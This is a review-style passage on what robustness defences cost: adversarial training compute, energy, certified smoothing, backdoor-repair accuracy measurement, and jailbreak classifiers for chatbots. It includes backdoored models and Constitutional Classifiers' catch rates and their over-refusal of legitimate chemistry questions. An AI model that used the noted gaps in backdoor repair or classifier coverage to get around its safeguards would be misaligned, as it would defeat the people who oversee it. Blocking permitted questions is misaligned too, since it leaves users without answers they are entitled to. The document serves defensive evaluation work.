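The most direct way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training is to use less of it in the search for adversarial examples. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods, most of which use a single search step. They reimplemented every method in the same software, used the same network for each dataset, banned extra data and trained each model three times. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and memory is peak GPU memory.

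| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (several search steps) | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
| PGD-AT-WA (the same, with averaged weights) | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-RS (one step from a random start) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS (a smoother version of FGSM-RS) | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB |
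| LIET (one step, with label information removed) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
| ELLE (one step, with a penalty for uneven loss) | 77.8% | 32.5% | 2,943 s | 2.50 GB |

FGSM-RS takes 27% as long to train as PGD-AT, but its clean accuracy is almost eight points lower. LIET offers a better trade-off between training time and accuracy. It takes 37% as long to train as PGD-AT-WA, with robust accuracy 0.5 points lower and clean accuracy 1.7 points lower.

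However, single-step methods can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's robust accuracy suddenly collapses to almost zero during training while its clean accuracy stays high. ELLE's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce this spread and the reported average. Under a weaker attack, ELLE's average was 50.7%, which largely hid the problem. Anyone using an unstable method therefore needs to train several models and test each with a strong attack. Three runs of FGSM-RS take 5,706 seconds, which uses up most of the time saved over PGD-AT.

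Some methods save time by using more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 200 classes, PGD-AT-WA takes 28,573 seconds and needs 4.6 GB of memory. One of the faster methods finishes in 10,623 seconds but needs 21.2 GB, more than many GPUs have. Another single-step method, GRAD-ALIGN, takes 35,944 seconds, longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace. LIET reaches slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT-WA in 40% of the time.

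Pan and Yao's results also show the accuracy trade-off more clearly than a leaderboard does, because they held so much constant, including the network and the training data. On CIFAR-100, the method with the highest clean accuracy reached 66.8% on clean images and 18.8% under attack. LIET reached 50.5% on clean images, about 16 points lower, and 26.6% under attack.

Pan and Yao did not include an undefended model, so their figures compare methods with one another but do not show how much training time adversarial training adds. The operation count gives a rough estimate. If FGSM-RS takes 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, an undefended model would need about 1,140 seconds, and PGD-AT would take about six times as long as that. Fixed work such as loading data would change the ratio.

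### Energy

Few researchers have measured how much electricity a defence uses. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, for the defence against poisoning in which models trained on separate portions of the data vote on each answer. They ran it on CIFAR-10 on a desktop computer and logged the power the process drew.

Splitting the training data into 500 portions instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of more than 10%. The increase is modest for 33 times as many models because each model trains on less data. The extra energy did not improve accuracy, which fell from above 80% to about 50%. The proportion of poisoned data made no clear difference to energy use. Losada and colleagues did not report the energy use of an undefended model, so their experiment shows how energy use changes with the number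 of portions, but not how much energy the defence adds.

*Towards Sustainable SecureML* (Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, 2024) compared a small undefended digit classifier with adversarially trained versions. Under one type of attack, it recorded carbon emissions 41% to 47% higher for the adversarially trained models. But some of its energy totals repeat the figure for memory, and the experiment ran for seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor. The study is therefore weak evidence about the energy needed to train a large robust model.

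Adding defences can reduce energy use. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) reports tests on neuromorphic hardware, chips loosely modelled on the brain that use less power when fewer of their units are active. Adding an input filter raised energy use, as expected. Two further layers of defence left fewer units active, and the fully defended system used less energy than the undefended one. Conventional GPUs usually save much less energy when units are inactive, so the result may not carry over to them.

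### Certified defences

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since someone may always find a better attack. Certified defences mathematically guarantee that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing, a leading certified defence, adds different random noise to many copies of an input, runs them all through the model and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the original input cannot alter the result.

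*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, gives the size of the guaranteed-safe region as:

*r* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 99% and *p*₂ = 1%, the radius *r* is about 1.16, measured as the combined size of all the pixel changes. Estimating the shares precisely takes many copies.

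Most of the computing therefore happens when the model is in use, and it is repeated for every input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) puts standard smoothing at 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and more than 120 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image from influential 2019 experiments on a single GPU. At that speed, certifying 50,000 images would take 64 days. Inputs other than images also require a lot of computing. *AdaptDel* (2025), which certifies inputs of varying length, uses 1,000 altered copies of each input to choose an answer and 4,000 to certify it.

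Stronger noise gives a larger safe region but lowers clean accuracy, so users of smoothing also face the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Faster versions have other drawbacks. The Laplace-bridged method replaces most of the sampling with an approximation and takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. A competing method is faster still, but first needs 180 to 190 hours of preparation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the number of forward passes from 2,000 to 51, using 50 to choose the answer and one for the certificate. However, its guarantee limits how often certificates are wrong on average and no longer covers each input individually. It also still takes 51 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, too much for many systems that must respond quickly.

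### Is the accuracy loss inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether robust models have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues compare natural error, the chance that a model gets an ordinary input wrong, with robust error, the chance that it gets the input wrong under at least one allowed change. Leaving the input alone counts as an allowed change, so a model's robust error can never be lower than its natural error. This does not settle whether reducing robust error must raise natural error.

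Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust training can reduce accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises their result as an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness for certain distributions of data. It also credits Ilyas and colleagues with the explanation that some features are useful for predicting the label but easy for an attacker to alter.

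Suppose fine fur texture identifies cats correctly 95% of the time and body shape 90% of the time. A model that relies on texture is more accurate on ordinary pictures, but tiny pixel changes can alter the texture. A robust model has to rely on shape, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures is lower.

This argument shows that a conflict is possible, but not that every real dataset has one or how large it must be. *FrameShield* calls the trade-off intrinsic to robust optimisation in general, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports.

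Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on the usual definition of robust error. It requires the model to give the same answer for every allowed version of an image, even if the change makes a different label more likely to be correct. A model that gave the true probability of every label would therefore count as less than perfectly robust. They propose a modified definition, SCORE, under which that model is the best possible.

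There is evidence that the usual definition causes problems. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, an AI model. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else. One picture labelled as a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. These figures are approximate because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that the standard test marks some reasonable answers as wrong.

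*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that certified robust accuracy has a ceiling, because no classifier can be right about every nearby version of an image if the correct label for some of those versions is uncertain.

Changing the definition has not removed the trade-off in practice. RobustBench lists SCORE models for CIFAR-100 alongside earlier models with the same architecture and the same number of synthetic images. With the larger of two networks, the SCORE model has 2.0 points more clean accuracy and 1.6 points less robust accuracy than the earlier one. With the smaller network, it has 1.3 points more clean accuracy and 1.0 point less robust accuracy. Other details of training may differ, but the pattern looks more like a different balance between clean and robust accuracy than an end to the trade-off.

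Mixed classifiers have had more success. They run an accurate network and a robust network on the same image and combine the outputs. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the confidence of the two networks before combining them, which requires no further training. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists this system at 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the top-ranked model.

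The mixed system needs more computing than the large WideResNet it contains. It has about 500 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the WideResNet, and both of its networks must process every image. It is also less impressive on CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy is 95.2% and its robust accuracy is 69.7%. Compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, it is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images and 4.0 points less accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best undefended model on the first CIFAR-10 test, but the accuracy it gives, 95.23%, belongs to an earlier mixed classifier that uses a third network to do the mixing.

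The latest results suggest that much of the loss seen in older models was avoidable. In one of Stalder and colleagues' comparisons, adding noise and filtering to an adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy from 64.4% to at least 70.9% and clean accuracy from 90.1% to 90.5%. One ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* is 0.4 points more accurate than its undefended match, although the match was trained with the older recipe. However, none of the 186 models equals the best undefended model on its test, and the closest is 3.8 points behind.

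A more decisive test would be to train each architecture twice on the same data with the same recipe, once with adversarial training and once without. Bunzel proposes testing both kinds of model under a common protocol, and training undefended versions of the architectures that have no published accuracy. Even then, a remaining gap could reflect the limits of current training methods rather than a limit inherent in the data.

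## What does removing a backdoor cost, and why can the reported figure mislead?

Unlike adversarial training, backdoor repair changes a model that has already been trained. Papers that propose a repair usually report that it lowers accuracy on clean inputs by a few percentage points or less. These figures depend heavily on details that have little to do with the backdoor, such as how thoroughly the researchers trained the poisoned model and how much clean data they gave the defender. Some repairs that work on small images leave the model no more accurate than guessing on a large image dataset.

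### How the repairs work

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides repairs into those that change the network's structure, mostly by pruning, and those that adjust its weights by further training. Nearly all need some images that the defender knows are clean. *BackdoorBench* normally allows 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

Fine-tuning on the clean images is the simplest repair. None of them contains the trigger, so training on them doesn't reinforce the backdoor and may erase it as the weights change. Fine-tuning often fails when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is low. Xu and colleagues tested it on 14 poisoned models, counting a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 removed none of the backdoors, while a rate of 0.05 removed all of them but reduced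 clean accuracy by about 4.3 points.

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses parts of the network that ordinary images leave idle. It has three steps:

1. Run clean images through the model and record how strongly each channel responds. A channel is a group of units that detects one feature.
2. Set the least active channels to zero.
3. Fine-tune the model to recover some of the lost accuracy.

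Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) instead disturbs the network's internal signals and prunes the channels most sensitive to the disturbance.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original model then trains on the clean images to reduce:

loss = error on the correct labels + *β* × difference between its attention maps and the teacher's

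The attention maps record which parts of a picture each stage of the network responds to, and *β* sets how closely the model must imitate the teacher. The method depends on the teacher no longer having the backdoor. Xu and colleagues had to replace their first teacher because they had fine-tuned it too gently to remove the backdoor.

Unlearning trains the model to stop responding to the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the method treats that pattern as a trigger and trains the model on images that carry it, with their correct labels. If no class stands out, it leaves the model unchanged. I-BAU and SAU search more broadly for changes that mislead the model and train it to resist them, much as adversarial training does. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL)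 works from the poisoned training data. Models tend to learn poisoned examples unusually quickly, so ABL selects the examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to forget them.

### The usual calculation

Researchers normally calculate the cost of a repair from the poisoned model alone:

reported cost = clean accuracy before repair − clean accuracy after repair

Wu and colleagues used BackdoorBench to run 32 defences against 20 attacks. With different networks, datasets and amounts of poison, this made 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The benchmark's defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines the two main results of each pairing:

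DER = ½ × [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

Suppose a repair cuts attack success by 90 points and clean accuracy by 2 points. Its rating is ½ × (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) = 0.94. If clean accuracy rises by 2 points instead, the second "max" sets the accuracy term to zero, and the rating is 0.95, the same as if accuracy had not changed.

The reported change in accuracy is the right figure for someone who knows that a model has a backdoor and wants to know how much accuracy the repair will take away. It does not isolate the effect of removing the backdoor, though many readers assume it does, because fine-tuning or pruning changes any model, including a clean one. The figure also depends on how well the poisoned model was trained, since a badly trained model can become more accurate simply because the repair trains it further.

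### Repairing a model that never had a backdoor

To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues gave each poisoned model a never-poisoned twin and put both through the same repair. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. The reported cost then splits exactly into two parts:

reported cost = tare + interaction

The interaction is whatever the poisoned model loses beyond what its twin loses. (A third term appears if a paper measures the cost from some model other than the poisoned one, but it is zero in all the figures below.)

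Fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10 lowered the poisoned model's clean accuracy from 91.64% to 90.63%, a reported cost of 1.01 points. It lowered the twin's clean accuracy from 93.71% to 93.58%, a tare of 0.13 points. The interaction was 1.01 − 0.13 = 0.88 points, so most of the reported cost arose only in the poisoned model.

Other repairs gave very different splits. The table shows averages in percentage points over eleven training runs. The Neural Cleanse averages cover only eight, because it failed to remove the backdoor in the other three. A negative cost is a gain in accuracy.

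| Repair | Reported cost | Tare (twin's loss) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |

Fine-pruning appears to be free, but it costs a clean model about one point. SAU costs a clean model almost twice its reported figure. This matters to anyone who repairs a downloaded model as a precaution. If the model has a backdoor with probability *p*, the expected loss is:

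(1 − *p*) × tare + *p* × reported cost

By this formula, fine-tuning has a lower cost than fine-pruning when *p* is below about 43%, and a higher cost above that. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of repairs whose cost ranking clearly reverses in this way on BadNets. None of the reversals had clear statistical support on two other attacks, so the 43% figure is only an illustration.

ABL is missing from the table because it badly damaged most of the twins, which lost 33 points on average. A clean training set has no poisoned examples to pick out, so ABL makes the model forget ordinary ones. The figure for ANP is too favourable because BackdoorBench chooses how much ANP prunes by checking attack success on test images that contain the real trigger, which a defender would not have. With a rule that did not use this information, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

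Xu and colleagues show that the interaction is not a safe measure of the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor itself. The poisoned model starts about two points below its twin, and a model that starts lower may respond differently to a repair even if it has no backdoor. They tested this on clean models that they had deliberately weakened. Models trained with some wrong labels lost 0.28 or 0.65 points less accuracy than the twin during repair, depending on how many labels were wrong. Models trained on too few images lost about the same as the twin or slightly more. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the starting gap how much of the interaction it explains. The tare avoids this problem because it is measured directly on a model with no backdoor to remove.

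### How one training setting turns a cost into a gain

Training usually begins with a high learning rate and lowers it towards the end, which lets the model settle and adds some accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and for most attacks the learning rate falls smoothly over that time. For three of the sixteen attacks that Xu and colleagues examined, the settings file schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training is already over. The inventors of these attacks had trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the original schedule for the reductions.

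WaNet, one of the three, uses a slight warping of the picture as its trigger. Its models finish training about two points less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning to remove the backdoor also completes that training, so the repair itself appears to improve accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows results for the never-poisoned twins, with the tare averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

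| Attack settings | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | falls | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | falls | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The same repairs raised or lowered a clean model's accuracy depending on the training schedule, which is part of neither the repair nor the backdoor. This held in all 44 training runs, eleven for each row. On the poisoned WaNet models, the repairs appeared to add about 3 points of accuracy under the supplied schedule but only 0.25 under the corrected one, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

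The effect also appeared with another of the three attacks, on CIFAR-100, with a different network and in a second toolkit. A repeat of the test with only 1% of the training data poisoned was inconclusive because the models mostly failed to learn the backdoors. Some repairs behave differently. ANP still lowered the WaNet twins' accuracy under the supplied schedule, while SAU and I-BAU left it about the same on average.

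Anyone who receives an under-trained model does benefit from the gain. But the gain comes from extra training, so an under-trained model without a backdoor would improve too.

### Consequences for rankings and published claims

Within a single attack, every repair starts from the same poisoned model, so a low starting point shifts all the reported costs equally. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ratings against a properly trained reference model, the ranking of the eight defences did not change. The low starting point matters when someone averages over several attacks or says that a repair improves on the undefended model.

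The DER formula makes the fault harder to notice because it turns negative costs into zeros. Among the cases Xu and colleagues checked in BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 results, this would happen in 13 of 15 for the three under-trained attacks and in none of 25 for well-trained ones.

To find out how far the error had spread, they collected 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and read in full 48 that propose backdoor defences. In two of the 48, a claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy, or even improves it, depends decisively on results for the under-trained models.

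The paper on a defence called TSBD reports that average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% before repair to 91.70% after. Without the two under-trained attacks in that average, it fell from 91.46% to 91.21%. Xu and colleagues also ran TSBD's published code on WaNet models. The code raised accuracy by 2.90 points in the poisoned model, but also by 1.11 points in its never-poisoned twin. With the corrected schedule, the twin's accuracy fell by 2.59 points.

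The other paper credits the CGD defence with improving accuracy on WaNet by 3.4 points through unlearning. In the new tests, CGD raised accuracy by 3.69 points on the poisoned model and 2.43 points on the twin, which has no backdoor, so about two thirds of the gain was unrelated to the backdoor.

Two of 48 papers is a small share, and both defences have other evidence in their favour. Only one person read and classified the papers, so another reader might have counted differently. None of the 48 papers mentions that the models are under-trained, although at least seven show the resulting gains in their tables.

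### How much clean data the defender has

Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data available for a repair. They used ten pairs of CIFAR-10 models, with one poisoned and one clean in each pair. The table shows how much accuracy the clean models lost and how many poisoned models lost their backdoor. One fine-pruning run did not finish in two of the columns.

| Share of training set available as clean data | 1% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
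|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning: loss on a clean model | 3.79 | 2.17 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| Fine-tuning: loss on a clean model | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Fine-tuning: backdoors removed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning lost 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and 0.28 points with all of it. Four well-known papers that Xu and colleagues examined report losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points for their own repairs. Varying the amount of clean data for a single repair produces almost that whole range, so comparing figures from papers that used different amounts is little help in judging which repair is better. The setting with the smallest loss is also unrealistic, since a defender who had the entire training set clean could train a new model.

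Fine-tuning with 1% of the data lowers accuracy only slightly because it barely changes the model, and it removed no backdoors. A small accuracy loss is therefore a good result only if the repair also removed the backdoor. The same problem affects BackdoorBench's results for other attacks. On four attacks with well-trained models, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each lowered accuracy by less than two points on average, but they removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 attempts.

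Whether removal succeeds can also depend on how the attacker trained the model. Fine-tuning with the benchmark's settings removed the BadNets backdoor from all eleven of the benchmark's models, but from only one of the eight that Xu and colleagues had trained with their own recipe.

Average clean accuracy may also hide uneven damage. If a repair lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on one of CIFAR-10's ten classes and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only one point. For this kind of reason, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes average accuracy from how well a repair preserves the model's ordinary performance.

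Xu and colleagues' main results come from small images and fairly small networks, and mostly from one toolkit. They also ran exploratory tests on language models but based no claims on them. In one, they repaired the same seven-billion-parameter model three times, using a different random selection of clean examples each time. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 8.60 points in one run and rose by 0.45 and 0.70 points in the others. For models like this, a single run could give a badly wrong estimate of how much the repair reduces performance.

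### Defences on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues tested 15 backdoor defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Some of the defences repair the model, while others filter the data or change the training. The researchers used four kinds of network and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and they also did runs on clean data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

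On the two smaller datasets, NAD and PDB best combined high clean accuracy with low attack success. PDB is a training method that plants the defender's own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. On ImageNet, NAD left the models unusable and PDB produced no results.

The table gives averages over the networks. Without a defence or an attack, the models averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet.

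| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no attack | ImageNet accuracy, no attack | ImageNet accuracy, 5% poisoned | ImageNet attack success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | no result | no result | no result |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 78.7% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

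With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, so NAD's models had lost everything they had learned. Their 50% attack success probably doesn't mean that half of the backdoors survived, because the figure was also 50% for models that never had a backdoor. A ruined model may assign every picture to the same class, and if that class is the attacker's target, every attack counts as a success.

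I-BAU's low attack success on ImageNet is equally misleading, because the models it produced were almost useless. BadExpert, which tries to detect inputs that contain a trigger, kept accuracy high but let most attacks through. Only Metasift worked on ImageNet. It selects a clean part of the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has only a finished model.

However, Metasift reached only 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 even without an attack, so dataset size can't fully explain the failures. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they concede that this probably made several look worse than they could be. NAD might do much better on ImageNet with a different learning rate. Default settings are still a reasonable test of how a defence performs on a new problem without expert tuning, and many defence papers give no method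 for choosing better settings.

The runs without an attack can also be roughly compared with the twins. NAD's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.6 points below that of undefended clean models, while Xu and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.33 points for NAD on well-trained CIFAR-10 twins. ABL showed the opposite pattern, losing no accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 models but 33 points on the CIFAR-10 twins. The cause of these differences is unclear because the two teams used different software, networks and settings, and some of Abad and colleagues' runs failed and dropped out of the averages. But these differences are much larger than the differences between repairs that papers typically report.

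Abad and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and only 15 of the 183 defences in their survey. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A single successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

### Running times

The three defences that did not finish within ten hours were PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering. All three have results for CIFAR-100 but none for ImageNet. Some ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. Abad and colleagues give the other running times only in a chart, which shows that a backdoor can change them. Some defences finish sooner on a clean model and others take longer, so a time measured only on poisoned models may be wrong for a precautionary check.

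*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives exact times for a much larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures and has about seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning took 25 minutes on two GPUs and left attack success at 98.4%. ANP took 2 hours 36 minutes and left it at 74.2%. Fine-pruning took 29 minutes and reduced it to 0.6%.

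The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, took 46 seconds on one GPU and reduced attack success to zero. It briefly fine-tunes the model on 64 clean examples, uses the result to estimate which directions in the weights belong to the backdoor, and removes them with a matrix calculation instead of retraining. These times are for one attack, BadNets. Fine-pruning's success did not carry over to the other attacks and models in the paper.

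## What do attack filters and agent defences cost ordinary users?

A filter runs on every request, unlike a backdoor repair, which runs once, so even a low error rate can affect many people. The share of legitimate requests or documents that filters block ranges from under 0.05% in one recent commercial system to over 40% in some research versions. Some published results also overstate how much protection a filter provides, because the test attacks were unusually easy to recognise or because many of the refusals came from the model behind the filter.

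### From a score to a decision

A typical filter scores each input and blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Researchers often summarise a filter's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a filter that ranks every attack above every legitimate input gets 1.

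AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every attack scores between 0.8 and 0.98 and every legitimate input scores below 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes no mistakes. If a change in the data halves all the scores, the attacks score between 0.4 and 0.49 and the legitimate inputs below 0.2. AUROC is still 1, but the filter no longer catches anything. An operator therefore needs to know the filter's catch rate and false positive rate at the threshold in use.

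Even these two rates do not show how many alarms are genuine, because that also depends on how common attacks are:

share of alarms that are real = *a* × *t* / (*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

Here *a* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* is the share of attacks caught and *f* is the false positive rate. The table shows the formula's results for a filter that catches 99% of attacks and receives a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is malicious.

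| False positive rate | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 of 100 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 0.05% | 99 of 100 | 500 | about 17% |

Improving the catch rate to 100% would stop one more attack. Halving the 1% false positive rate would spare about 5,000 legitimate requests.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Claude Fable 5 has a new classifier that "in over 99% of cases" blocks the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls. To work out how such a classifier affects ordinary users, an operator would also need its false positive rate and an estimate of how often people try the technique.

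### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for filters on its chatbot, Claude. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content to allow and forbid. A language model wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers used these to train two classifiers. One classifies the user's input, and the other scores the reply after each token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold.

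The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

The paper's summary reports that more than 3,000 hours of human attacks produced no universal jailbreak (a method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field) and that refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. These two results come from different versions of the system.

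| Version | Forbidden topics | Attacks in the test | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Over 3,000 hours of human attempts | About 44% refused |
| Improved | The same | A sample of the attacks on the prototype | About 1.74% false positives |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | Automated attacks | Refusals up 0.38 points |

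Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run a popular chatbot that refuses 44% of its traffic. The version that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points refused over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. This is good evidence that filtering can work with an acceptable increase in refusals, but people had not spent thousands of hours trying to defeat that version.

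The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The effect on chemists is also much larger than the average. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

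The classifiers also increased the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from Anthropic's prices per token, using 1,000 real exchanges averaging about 19,320 input and 607 output tokens. Together, the classifiers read all of these tokens again, which roughly doubles the number processed, but the cost rises by much less because they are smaller, cheaper models than the one they protect. The estimate assumes an efficient set-up and does not cover how much longer users wait.

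### The 2026 version and its baselines

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by checking most traffic with only a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. A high probe score leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low without blocking many legitimate users.

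The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing, previous system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and reply together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
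| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is relative to the cost of the previous filter, whereas the 2025 overhead of 23.7% is relative to the cost of running the protected model. Comparing the two directly would suggest that the overhead fell to about a seventh of its former level, but it fell to about 1/29.

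Multiplying 23.7% by 3.5% gives an overhead of about 0.8% of the model's cost. The figure is approximate because the "previous generation" in the table uses a different output classifier from the 2025 system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model, since the separate classifier would cost the same.

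The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. The drop is about 32% from the previous generation's 0.073% in the table. It is 97% from the 1.74% false positive rate of the 2025 version closest in subject matter, which covered all four kinds of weapon. None of these comparisons is exact. The 0.38 points are an increase in refusals across conversations, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries the new system flagged.

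That share includes any real attacks the system caught, so if there were any, the false positive rate must be lower than 0.05%. If one query in 10,000 was malicious and the system caught 99% of malicious queries, about a fifth of the flagged queries were real attacks.

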